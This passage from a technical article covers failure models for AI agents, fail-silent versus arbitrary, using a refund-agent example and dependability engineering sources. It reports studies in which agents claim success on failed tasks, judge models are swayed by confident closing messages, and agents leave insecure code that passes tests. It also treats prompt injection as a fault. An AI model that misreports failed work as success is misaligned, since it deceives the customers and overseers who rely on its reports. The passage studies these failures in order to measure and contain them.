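# Choosing a failure model for AI components in agentic systems: fail-silent or arbitrary output

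## What a failure model is and how it applies to an AI component

A failure model specifies how a component can fail and how many components can fail at the same time. Engineers who build reliable systems from unreliable parts choose it early because it determines which protections the system needs. A spare is enough for a part that can fail only by stopping, but not for one that can also deliver a plausible wrong answer, because then nothing signals that the system should switch to the spare.

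The idea of a failure model comes from dependability engineering, the discipline behind fly-by-wire aircraft and railway automation. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the discipline's classical principles and considers how they apply to systems that use AI and machine learning. Some writers call the failure model a "fault hypothesis". Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, calls it the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. His version specifies the unit that fails as a whole, the ways it can fail, how often it fails, how the system detects the failure, and how long recovery takes.

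An AI component consists of a model and the code that calls it. The rest of the system treats them as one unit with inputs and outputs, and that unit fails as a whole. An engineer's assumptions about how it fails can range from *fail-silent* to *arbitrary*. A fail-silent component never delivers a wrong result. When it fails, it either delivers nothing or explicitly reports that it could not do the task. A component with arbitrary failures can deliver any output at any time.

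### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and passes them to a language-model agent with access to its order database and payment service. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and issues or refuses the refund. It then tells the customer what it did and logs it in the shop's case record. The agent can go wrong in at least seven ways.

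| Kind of failure | Example | What the rest of the system can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The agent's process dies and handles no further requests. | No output until someone restarts it |
| Omission | One request gets no answer; the requests after it go through normally. | A gap |
| Late answer | The refund goes out after ten minutes, although the shop's deadline is one minute. | A result after the deadline |
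| Signalled refusal | The agent returns "I could not process this request". | An explicit notice of failure |
| Wrong value | The agent refunds £180 on an £18 order and reports success. | An ordinary-looking result |
| Inconsistent output | The customer receives "refund approved" while the case record receives "refused". | An ordinary-looking result at each recipient; only a comparison exposes the conflict |
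| Attacker-chosen output | A customer's message contains instructions to the model, and the agent refunds goods that the customer never sent back. | An ordinary-looking result, possibly worded to pass checks |

A signalled refusal is different from refusing a refund, which is part of the agent's job and often correct. If the agent refuses a refund in error, the failure counts as a wrong value.

The agent's outputs include its calls to the payment service as well as its text. If the connection drops after the payment call but before the reply, the customer receives no reply even though the money has moved. A claim that the agent is fail-silent therefore has to cover every action the agent can trigger.

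### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

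Suppose the shop's developers forgot to say in the agent's instructions that clearance items are not refundable. The omission is a fault, and it stays dormant until a customer asks for a refund on a clearance item. The agent's working text then contains the line "order eligible for refund", which is an error. The agent fails when it calls the payment service to issue the refund. If the payment service has its own copy of the rule and rejects the call, the agent has still failed, but the shop's refund system as a whole has not. What counts as a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary, so a failure model has to specify that boundary.

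An external fault usually does harm only if an internal fault enables it to. Avižienis and colleagues call such an internal fault a *vulnerability*. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process, fits this scheme well. The planted text is a malicious external fault, and the model's tendency to follow it is a vulnerability that its developers left unintentionally.

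Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against the function that the system should perform, and the written specification can itself be wrong. An agent that denies a refund to a customer whose parcel arrived crushed may comply with the written refund policy and still fail. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable" and that recognising one may take judgement, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count an agent's failures.

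A failure model describes only what crosses the component's boundary. The engineer needs to know which wrong refunds are possible, but not which fault in a network of billions of parameters produced one. Designers of aircraft computers took this approach in the 1970s. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (Wensley et al., 1978), which describes the SIFT computer (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), notes that older research had concentrated on single wires stuck at one or zero. Because integrated circuits could fail in far more complex and subtle ways, the paper distinguishes only between failed and non-failed units.

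### Failing in time and failing in value

*Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004), which restates work Powell published in 1992, classifies failures by timing and by value. Timing failures occur when a component stops for good, omits single answers, answers too early or too late, or behaves with no pattern. Value failures occur when it delivers either what Powell calls a non-code value or an arbitrary one.

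A non-code value lies outside the set of legal outputs, so the receiver can recognise it as a failure from its form. If the refund agent has to return either "issue" with an amount or "refuse" with a reason, a half-finished sentence is non-code. Powell classes such outputs as signalled. An explicit "I could not process this request" belongs with them. Both count as benign because the receiver can detect that it has no usable answer and pass the case to a clerk. A refund of £180 on an £18 order is a legal output with the wrong content, so the receiver cannot detect the failure from its form.

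The time dimension depends on a deadline. According to Powell, one process can declare that another has failed if no reply arrives within 2Δ + σ, where Δ is the longest time a message can take to travel and σ is the longest time the other process can take to react, provided that the communication bound is guaranteed. With one second for each message and 58 seconds for the agent, the shop can give up after a minute. Without a guaranteed bound, the shop's software cannot tell an agent that has stopped from one that is slow. It can still set a deadline of a minute, but a missed deadline does not prove that the agent has failed. If the software starts a second attempt at 60 seconds and the first one finishes at 70, the customer may get the money twice. Discarding late answers turns them into omissions only if the answer is a message that has no effect until someone accepts it.

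### From the most restrictive model to the least

*The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) orders the failure models so that each one includes all those before it.

1. *Fail-stop*: the component ceases to operate and alerts the others.
2. *Crash*: the component halts or loses its internal state. An alert may or may not follow, so every fail-stop failure is also a crash.
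3. *Omission*: the component misses a deadline or does not begin a task. A crash is the omission of every task from some moment on.
4. *Timing*: the component finishes too early, too late or never. "Never" takes in the omissions.
5. *Incorrect computation*: correct inputs do not lead to the correct result. The mistake may lie in the timing or in the content, and every observer sees the same mistake.
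6. *Authenticated Byzantine*: the component may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients, except alter an authenticated message without detection.
7. *Byzantine*: the component may do anything that the system makes possible.

The order has no separate class for signalled refusals, but Powell's value dimension does. The fail-silent behaviour an AI component might show covers fail-stop, crash and omission failures, and signalled refusals. Incorrect computation is the first class in the order that includes wrong refunds.

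Because the classes are nested, a broader assumption holds whenever a narrower one does. For example, the omission assumption covers a component that only crashes, but the crash assumption doesn't cover one that occasionally skips a request and carries on. The Byzantine assumption allows any behaviour, so nothing a single component does can refute it, although more components can fail at once than the design assumed. A broader assumption requires more equipment and effort. Barborak and colleagues observe that the healthy parts reach agreement more easily when a fault model contains more constraints, and the number of copies a design needs grows as constraints are removed.

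Inconsistent output is a separate class because checks at any single receiver miss it. Kopetz gives the example of a car with an electronic brake at each wheel. A faulty unit sends a brake command slightly outside the specified range, which the two left brakes accept and the two right brakes reject. The car turns, even though each brake works within its own specification. In the refund case, the customer has a well-formed approval and the clerk has a well-formed refusal in the case record. The conflict becomes apparent when the customer complains.

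### Two meanings of "silent"

Dependability engineering treats silence as the safe case. Avižienis and colleagues define a *silent failure* as one in which a system delivers no service, and a *fail-silent system* as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, silent. Writers on AI usually use "silent failure" for the opposite case, in which a model produces a wrong answer and nobody notices. A fail-silent component therefore does not have "silent failures" in the AI sense. The dependability literature calls this dangerous event an *unsignalled failure*. In work on AI, *unsignalled wrong output* is a clearer name because readers cannot mistake it for an absence of output.

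Avižienis and colleagues define a *fail-stop* system as one that fails only by halting, whether its output then freezes or vanishes. A *fail-safe* system is one whose failures are all minor, whatever form they take. A refund agent that sometimes overpays by a penny could be fail-safe without being fail-silent. All these definitions include the qualification "to an acceptable extent", so deciding whether a component belongs to a class means measuring how closely it fits.

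The mechanism that signals a failure can itself fail, either by giving no signal when a real failure occurs or by raising a false alarm. A refund agent that answers "I could not process this request" to straightforward cases is raising false alarms. These don't cause any wrong payments, but a clerk has to deal with each one.

### Where the two models came from

The arbitrary model grew out of work on the SIFT computer. As Barborak and colleagues recount, its designers had to keep the computer's clocks synchronised even if one of them was faulty. To guarantee a given level of reliability, they could ignore a kind of clock behaviour only if they could prove it sufficiently improbable, so they assumed nothing about how a faulty clock would behave. In 1980, Pease and colleagues extended the result from clocks to general agreement among processors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak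 and Pease, 1982) then recast the problem as a story in which generals around an enemy city must agree by messenger on a common plan, while traitors among them may say anything to anyone.

The classic statement of the restrictive model appeared at almost the same time, in *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983). The paper bases a design method on a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before its effects become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) breaks this down into three properties. The processor halts instead of making an erroneous change that others could see. Other processors can detect that it has halted. Part of its storage survives the failure, and the others can read it to take over the work. For the refund agent, this would mean that it stops before making the wrong payment call, that the shop's monitoring registers the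 stop, and that a clerk can see from an intact case record which refunds have already gone out.

Schneider wrote that most real processors "are not even good approximations" of fail-stop processors. His paper shows how a designer can approximate fail-silent behavior using ordinary processors, which can fail arbitrarily. Several processors run the same program, separate storage processes compare their write requests, and the whole group halts the first time the requests differ. Schneider used agreement protocols from the Byzantine work to keep the storage processes consistent. The construction works as long as the number of failures stays below a chosen limit. No finite amount of hardware can remove the need for a limit, because enough failures would disable every detector.

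### Accident and malice

The SIFT team's problem was broken hardware, although the talk of traitors suggests an enemy. Arbitrary failure covers both causes, because the failure model permits every output, including harmful ones, whatever their origin. An *adversarial failure* is an arbitrary failure in which the output is chosen to cause harm or escape detection. With an AI component, an outside attacker may choose the output, but it is also possible that the AI model itself produces such output without an attacker.

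If a design is proven to survive any behaviour of one failed part, the proof holds whether a cosmic ray or an attacker caused the failure. Theorists therefore assume the worst case, in which the faulty parts collude with complete knowledge of the system. No design could survive such an adversary without some limits on its power. Barborak and colleagues list several, including that the adversary controls only a minority of the processors and cannot predict random events.

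The distinction also matters when an engineer wants to quantify the assumption. *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage* (Freiling and Armknecht) reports a discussion of this between safety and security specialists. In safety work, the assumptions are usually fixed for a given scenario and often measurable, like the rate at which bits flip in memory, and the protective mechanism does not change them. A security assumption is set by an expert and must be checked regularly because it can change without warning. Attackers also respond to defences, bypassing a weak one and perhaps going elsewhere when they meet a strong one.

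Suppose the shop counts ten accidental wrong refunds among 10,000 requests. If the model and the mix of requests stay the same, it can expect about ten in the next 10,000. This rate does not predict how many wrong refunds an attacker can cause, because an attacker who finds a wording that produces one can send it a hundred times the next morning and change it once the shop starts to filter for it.

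### Coverage, and three ways to build for failure

*Coverage* is the probability that a failure is of the assumed kind. For the fail-silent assumption, it is the share of failures in which the component signals the problem or produces nothing. Coverage doesn't measure how often the component fails. Suppose a refund agent fails on 200 requests a month, 150 times by a refusal or missing answer and 50 times by a wrong result, so its coverage is 75%. Another agent fails on 1,000 requests a month, 990 times by a refusal or missing answer and 10 times by a wrong result, so its coverage is 99%. The second agent sends out fewer wrong results despite having five times as many failures.

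Engineers have measured such shares for hardware by fault injection, which means deliberately damaging a system and recording how it fails. Kopetz gives orders of magnitude for timing failures. Components with no error detector failed silently about 50 times for every non-silent failure, a coverage of roughly 98%. Adding a guardian, a unit that blocks messages sent at the wrong moment, to the component itself raised the ratio to about 1,000 to one. With an independent guardian outside the component, the experiments produced no non-silent failures. These figures measure only timing, not whether a message's content is right, which is the harder question for a language model.

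Coverage limits what any design can achieve, because even perfect protection against the assumed failures doesn't protect against any others. An engineer can respond in three ways to a component that may deliver wrong output.

One option is to make the component fail-silent. A checker examines each proposed refund and allows or blocks it, so that the rest of the system receives a correct result or none. Kopetz insists that the detector must not fail together with the component it monitors. He would not assume that a detector on the same chip is independent, because it shares a power supply and a timing source with the component. A model that reviews its own answer may not be independent either, because it uses the same weights and reads the same misleading customer message.

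Another approach is to run several replicas of the component on the same request and use the majority result. This works even when a wrong output can't be recognised by itself, but the replicas must not all go wrong on the same request.

The third is containment, which limits the effects of any output. The payment service might accept only one refund per order and never more than the customer paid. Kopetz's architecture does something similar in hardware. Its communication channel may lose messages but cannot generate any of its own, so the design rules out one class of failure.

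A single system can combine all three, because each component has its own failure model. Powell describes several such systems. In Delta-4, a project for factory automation and business systems, the host computers could fail arbitrarily, but the self-checking controllers that connected them to the network were assumed to fail only by crashing. The shop could likewise assume nothing about how its language model fails, and assume fail-silent behavior only for the few lines of ordinary code that guard the payment service.

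## Measuring how an AI component fails

A component's coverage depends on the work it does, so an engineer has to run the component on that work and examine the runs that fail. An agent usually ends a run with a message about what it did, but a measurement based on that message is of little use unless somebody checks the message against the database.

### The procedure

The shop could measure its refund agent in six steps.

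1. Divide the work into task types, such as full refunds, refunds for one item in a larger order, claims for damaged goods, and requests that the policy forbids.
2. Collect tasks of each type that resemble real requests. Old cases from the shop's records are a good source. For each task, write down the correct final state, including which refund should exist, for what amount, and what should stay unchanged.
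3. Run the whole component, with the instructions, code and tools it will have in production, on copies of the order database and the payment service. Reset the copies before each run.
4. Compare the final state with the correct one. The run succeeds if they match and fails if they don't, whatever the agent reports.
5. Sort the failed runs. A failure counts as signalled if the agent delivered nothing or an explicit notice, and left no wrong change behind. It counts as unsignalled if the agent delivered a wrong result as if it were right. Keep unclear cases in a group of their own.
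6. Compute the coverage for each task type.

If a task type produces S signalled failures, U unsignalled ones and A ambiguous ones, its coverage is between S / (S + U + A), if all the ambiguous failures were unsignalled, and (S + A) / (S + U + A), if they were all signalled.

An agent may pay out the wrong amount and then tell the customer that it could not process the request. That run counts as an unsignalled failure because the message hides the payment. A false alarm can also cost money. If the agent issues the right refund but reports that it failed, a clerk who believes the report may pay the customer again.

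A tester can add broken tools to the exercise, such as a payment service that returns errors. Past requests remain a poor guide to attacks.

### False success in customer-service agents

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, applied much the same procedure to published benchmark runs. Advani calls a run a *false success* when the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the environment shows that it did not. This is the usual form of unsignalled wrong output from an agent.

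The larger dataset contains 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program plays the customer. The runs cover eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as flight changes, refunds and device troubleshooting. The benchmark scores each run 1 or 0 by comparing the final state with a specification, and 1,730 runs failed.

Advani then sorted the failures by applying search patterns to the agent's last message. One set of patterns matches claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and another matches admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A run is a false success if its last message matches only the claim patterns, an honest failure if it matches only the admission patterns, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with the patterns in 91.5%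 of cases, but it included no ambiguous runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 38–55% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 28–52% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 79–97% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% | 44–64% |

The coverage column follows from Advani's shares, and the ambiguous cases determine the width of each range. Even at the top of the range, nearly half of the airline and retail failures came with a claim of success.

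Retail is the domain closest to the refund agent. Agents in that domain failed in 22% of runs, and about 10% of all runs ended in a false success. At those rates, the shop's 10,000 monthly requests would produce about 2,200 failures, and the agent would report success in about 1,040 of them. These figures are only illustrative, because benchmark tasks may be harder than an average refund request.

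The coverage figures may also be too high. Advani applies the patterns only to the closing message, so an agent that changed the wrong order and then handed the customer to a human counts as an honest failure. Under the procedure above, it would count as an unsignalled failure.

In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can check the state independently of the agent. Advani hypothesizes that this check may suppress false success. The benchmark has only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and that domain differs from the other two in other ways besides the customer's access.

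The differences between models are as large as those between domains. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in roughly 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. Even if every ambiguous case counts as signalled, coverage ranges from 87% for GPT-5.2 to 21% for the Qwen model. An engineer who replaces the model behind an agent therefore has to measure coverage again. The Qwen model produces long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that in its false successes this reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked and no check of whether it had.

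Advani's second dataset, from the AppWorld benchmark, doesn't require interpreting text, because the agent ends each task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. The tasks involve personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and unit tests check what the agent actually changed. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in that field, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success", so the coverage is 24%.

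That figure leaves out 1,042 runs that stopped without writing a status. Counting them all as signalled failures would double coverage to about 51%, but this assumes that none of them made a wrong change before stopping.

The AppWorld models are GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. They are about two years old or older, so neither percentage describes current agents. The dataset is more useful for confirming that false success is not a by-product of Advani's search patterns. False success made up a larger share of failures on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). The share also varied by app, from 65% in Amazon tasks to 94.5% in Spotify tasks. Advani attributes the lower Amazon figure to tasks that require concrete actions, such as placing an order, where failure is harder to hide.

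### Can another model do the checking?

Because comparing databases takes work, many teams instead give the transcript of a run to a second language model, called a judge, and ask it whether the agent completed the task. Advani tried five judge models on 295 tau2-bench runs, with five prompt styles. One included a checklist, and another left out the agent's closing message.

The results use AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached 0.64. It scored 0.63 when Advani gave it the task specification, including the expected actions, so lack of information was apparently not the obstacle. Three of the judges rated failed runs with confident closing language as more complete than failed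 runs with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Advani trained much simpler classifiers, which use only the frequency of words and word pairs, and they did better than the judges. They scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. If a team reviews the 10% of runs that each method rates most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. Half of the classifier's flags are false alarms. For every 10,000 runs that end in either a real or a false success, the team would read 1,000, find about 500 false successes and miss about 200.

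The classifier doesn't replace the measurement, because somebody has to label its training examples first. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest version's score back to about 0.8.

On AppWorld, Advani reports a best score of 0.54 for the judges and 0.95 for the classifier, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the test set contained only false successes and honest failures, with no real successes. The judges had to decide whether the agent completed its task, and the right answer was always "no", so even a perfect judge would score about 0.5. The classifier learned to separate two groups that the status field already separates. The evidence against judges therefore comes from tau2-bench, and it covers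 only judge models from 2025 or earlier. A newer judge may do better, and a team can test this with a few hundred labelled runs.

### Coverage on questions answered from memory

For factual questions, a public benchmark reports a number that converts into coverage. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes the benchmark's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model under test has no tools or documents, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident and to prefer no answer to a wrong one. A grading model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

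With c, p, i and a for the numbers of responses in those four groups, the benchmark defines

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The denominator of the hallucination rate is every question the model did not get right. If each of these counts as a failure, the rate is the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer as if it were right, and one minus the rate is the model's coverage. This match is slightly inexact because partial answers, such as "25" where the reference is "24.8", are not exactly wrong but also carry no warning.

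The current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions correct. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, is 46, so it answered 22% of the questions incorrectly. Since it did not get 32% of the questions right, its hallucination rate is about 69% (22/32) and its coverage is about 31%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and so a coverage of 96%.

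Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. It therefore answers about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. It gives fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but less than a quarter as many wrong ones, so a team that cares mainly about avoiding wrong answers would choose it.

A new model can be more accurate than its predecessor but have lower coverage. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67.2% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1 on the older question set, against 65.4% for Fable 5. The new model attempted more questions, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, so coverage fell from 36% to 27%.

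High coverage alone does not show that a model is useful, because a model that declined every question would have 100% coverage. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model, with a net score of zero, would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested, when the best net score was 4.8. In an August 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. An engineer should therefore report coverage together with the success rate and the date.

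These numbers don't apply to the refund agent. Its model can look up the order instead of relying on memory, but it can also move money, which the benchmark does not test. The benchmark's instructions also invite the model to abstain, and the shop's instructions may not.

### When the check itself is too narrow

Comparing the final state with a specification finds only the errors that the specification covers. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python tasks with known security weaknesses to seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid runs. They counted code that did not parse or failed its functional tests as an explicit failure. In 252 runs, the code passed the tests but triggered a warning in a later security check, and manual review confirmed that 170 of these were insecure.

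In one task, the original code built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed. Several frameworks include a reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases.

The 170 cases are 16.5% of all runs, not of all failures, so calculating coverage also requires the number of explicit failures. That number should include the 20 runs that Bai and colleagues excluded for timing out, crashing or breaking off, since those are signalled failures. Bai and colleagues also selected tasks to find varied kinds of failure, so 16.5% is not a general rate for coding agents. Of the 170 cases, 107 come from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, so running more agents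 on the same tasks adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests.

Refunds have the same difficulty, because the agent can send the correct amount to the correct customer after skipping an identity check that the policy requires. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found breaches of procedure in 27–78% of the runs that an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark counted as successes. The shop has to include such steps in its description of a correct outcome, or its failure count will be too low.

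### Failures in daily operation

Unlike a benchmark, a live system has no correct answers supplied in advance. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in which the system failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks of its configuration and behaviour, yet about 70% of the failures were found because a person read the output and thought it looked odd.

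| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A quirk of an old command shell disabled a watchdog's own alarm |
| A design assumption does not hold | 4 | The model left out one line, and every later field in the message moved up a place |
| The software loses an error or its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
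| A model turns an error into content | 4 | An overnight digest reported a crisis at a technology company that had not happened |
| Somebody omits a step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

The invented crisis began when a malformed character made a request fail. The software wrote the error messages where the next step expected notes. A language model told to find themes in the notes then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". For the component as a whole it is an arbitrary failure, although it started as an ordinary error that a simpler program might have reported.

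Wu also reports an omission, which the fail-silent assumption allows. The agent saved notes in a file that had a special meaning for the surrounding software, and for the next 13 hours every message from the user got an empty reply. The failure lasted that long because no other part of the system checked for missing replies.

Wu's study can't supply a coverage figure because it leaves out obvious crashes and failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without an independent check, and Wu warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The study is still good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests while its output is wrong or missing for weeks. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the system's output as a user would.

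### Faults in the service beneath the model

Most companies rent their model from a provider, so the provider's servers are part of the component. When those servers go down, the refund agent gets an error or no reply, and the shop can see that. Wu describes an earlier study of 156 serious incidents in model-serving systems, in which the failures appeared as lost availability and slow responses. A provider can also continue to answer every request but give worse answers.

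According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company's incident notices, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic status* (2025).

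A second case followed in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool Claude Code and two related products, but not the programming interface through which other companies call the model. One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made this happen at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive (Willison, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). The complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described different symptoms.

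An engineer who tested only the bare model that spring would have found nothing wrong with it, which is why the procedure runs the whole component and why one measurement before launch is not enough. The shop can repeat a fixed set of test requests every day and compare the results with the first measurement. A fault that affects a small percentage of requests may still take many runs to detect.

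Outages can also inflate coverage. The agent with 150 signalled failures and 50 wrong results in a month has a coverage of 75%. If the provider is down for a day and another 800 requests time out, 950 of 1,000 failures are signalled and coverage rises to 95%, but the shop still has 50 wrong refunds. The shop should count outages separately from failures that occur while the service is running.

### Common measurement errors

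Some measurements count only the failures that the agent itself reports. They always find a coverage of 100%, because unreported failures never enter the count. In AppWorld, two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail" and wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs they finished, so their status field did not indicate whether the work was right.

Pooling task types hides the ones with low coverage. Suppose the refund agent signals 114 of its 120 failures on full refunds and 36 of its 80 failures on partial refunds. Its overall coverage is 75%, but its coverage is 95% for full refunds and 45% for partial ones. If a sale doubles the number of partial refunds, overall coverage drops to 66% even though the agent hasn't changed. The tau2-bench total also hides differences between task types. Its range of 44–64% is entirely below the telecom range and mostly above the retail range.

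Using a judge model as the ground truth inflates the coverage estimate, because the judge is most likely to miss unsignalled wrong results, the failures that matter most. Suppose a judge recognises all 150 signalled failures but only 13% of the 50 wrong results, the share that Advani's best judge found when it could flag one run in ten. The shop would count six or seven wrong results and compute a coverage of 96% instead of the true 75%.

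Grading a short answer against a reference, as in AA-Omniscience, is much easier for a model than deciding from a transcript whether an agent did what it claims. Jackson and colleagues also chose their grading model by comparing several candidates with human graders. The shop can test its own judge in a similar way by having a clerk check a random sample of the runs that the judge passed as successful against the payment records.

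## Choosing the failure assumption

An engineer can choose between the fail-silent and the arbitrary assumption by answering three questions:

1. What does a missing result cost, and what does a wrong one cost?
2. What is the component's coverage?
3. Could anyone, including the model itself, steer the failures?

The answers depend on the job as well as the model. The shop might use one language model both to issue refunds and to draft replies that a clerk edits before sending. The shop may have to assume arbitrary output when the model issues refunds, but it can tolerate almost any failure in the drafts.

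### What a missing result costs, and what a wrong one costs

Making a component fail-silent replaces wrong results with missing ones, which is worth the effort only if a missing result does less harm. Aircraft system designers have to consider this for each function. In a *functional hazard assessment*, they list the ways the function can fail and rate the effect of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Failures with more severe ratings have to be rarer.

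*AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) is US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for small airplanes. Its sample ratings have one column for the total loss of a function and another for misleading output or a malfunction without warning.

| Function | Total loss | Misleading output or malfunction without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Display of altitude | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Display of engine thrust | Minor | Hazardous |
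| Display of flight path vector | Minor | Major |
| Display of attitude (roll and pitch) | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Electronic primary flight controls | Catastrophic | Hazardous to catastrophic |

The flight path vector shows why the columns differ. The FAA expects a pilot who loses this display to notice and use the others, whereas a misleading display could lead the pilot to manoeuvre on false information for a while. For terrain warning systems, the guidance allows loss of the system once in 1,000 flight hours, but a misleading display from an undetected failure only once in 10,000 flight hours.

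The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014) applies the same distinction to the displays of large airliners. It rates the loss of required readings for more than one engine as hazardous, but misleading readings for more than one engine as catastrophic. If the power reading is too high during takeoff, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle. The FAA notes that it has debated this rating many times and kept it.

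A silent failure can be as bad as wrong output, or worse. The airliner guidance rates the loss of all heading displays as catastrophic, but misleading headings on both pilots' main displays as only major to hazardous. The small-airplane ratings for electronic flight controls assume that the pilot has no manual backup, so losing the controls is at least as bad as a malfunction.

A missing result does little harm only if somebody notices it and can take over. The FAA rates the loss of a small airplane's autopilot as minor if there is a warning and major if there is none. The refund agent meets this condition as long as clerks are on duty and the shop's software reports every unanswered request. A fraud alarm might not meet it, because a missing alert looks the same as a day without fraud.

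The harm from a wrong result also depends on how much the component is allowed to do. An autopilot malfunction is major if the autopilot controls one axis with limited authority, hazardous if it controls several axes with limited authority, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited. Similarly, an agent that can refund at most $50 without approval can do less damage per mistake than one with no limit.

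For the calculations below, suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $80 on average, including the time to sort it out, and each request the agent hands over takes $6 worth of a clerk's time. One wrong refund then costs as much as about 13 hand-offs, so the shop can afford many unnecessary hand-offs to prevent one wrong refund.

### Why coverage limits dependability

A proof that a system works usually has the form "if the components fail only in these ways, and no more than k of them fail, the system delivers correct service". Powell expresses the consequence as a formula. If X stands for the assumptions in the proof,

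P(system works) = P(system works, given X) × P(X) + ε.

The term ε is the chance that the system works even though the assumptions do not hold. An engineer cannot count on this, so the highest reliability they can claim for any design based on the assumptions is P(X), the probability that the assumptions hold for the whole mission.

The arbitrary assumption is at least as likely to hold as the fail-silent one, but X also includes the claim that no more than k units fail. A more permissive assumption about how units fail requires more units, which makes it more likely that more than k of them fail. Powell therefore concludes that permissive assumptions have higher coverage but do not necessarily produce a more dependable system.

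His example uses units with a mean life of five years on a mission of ten hours. Five years are about 43,800 hours, so the probability that a given unit fails during the mission is

q = 10 / 43,800 = 0.000228.

Let p be the coverage of the fail-silent assumption. Powell compares two designs that each tolerate one failure of the assumed kind.

A system of two fail-silent units fails if either unit fails non-silently or if both fail. The probability of system failure is about 2q(1 − p) + q².

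In a design with four units that may fail arbitrarily, the system fails if any two units fail. Four units form six pairs, so the probability of system failure is about 6q². Coverage does not appear in this formula because the design allows for every kind of failure.

| Design | Coverage p | Probability of system failure in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
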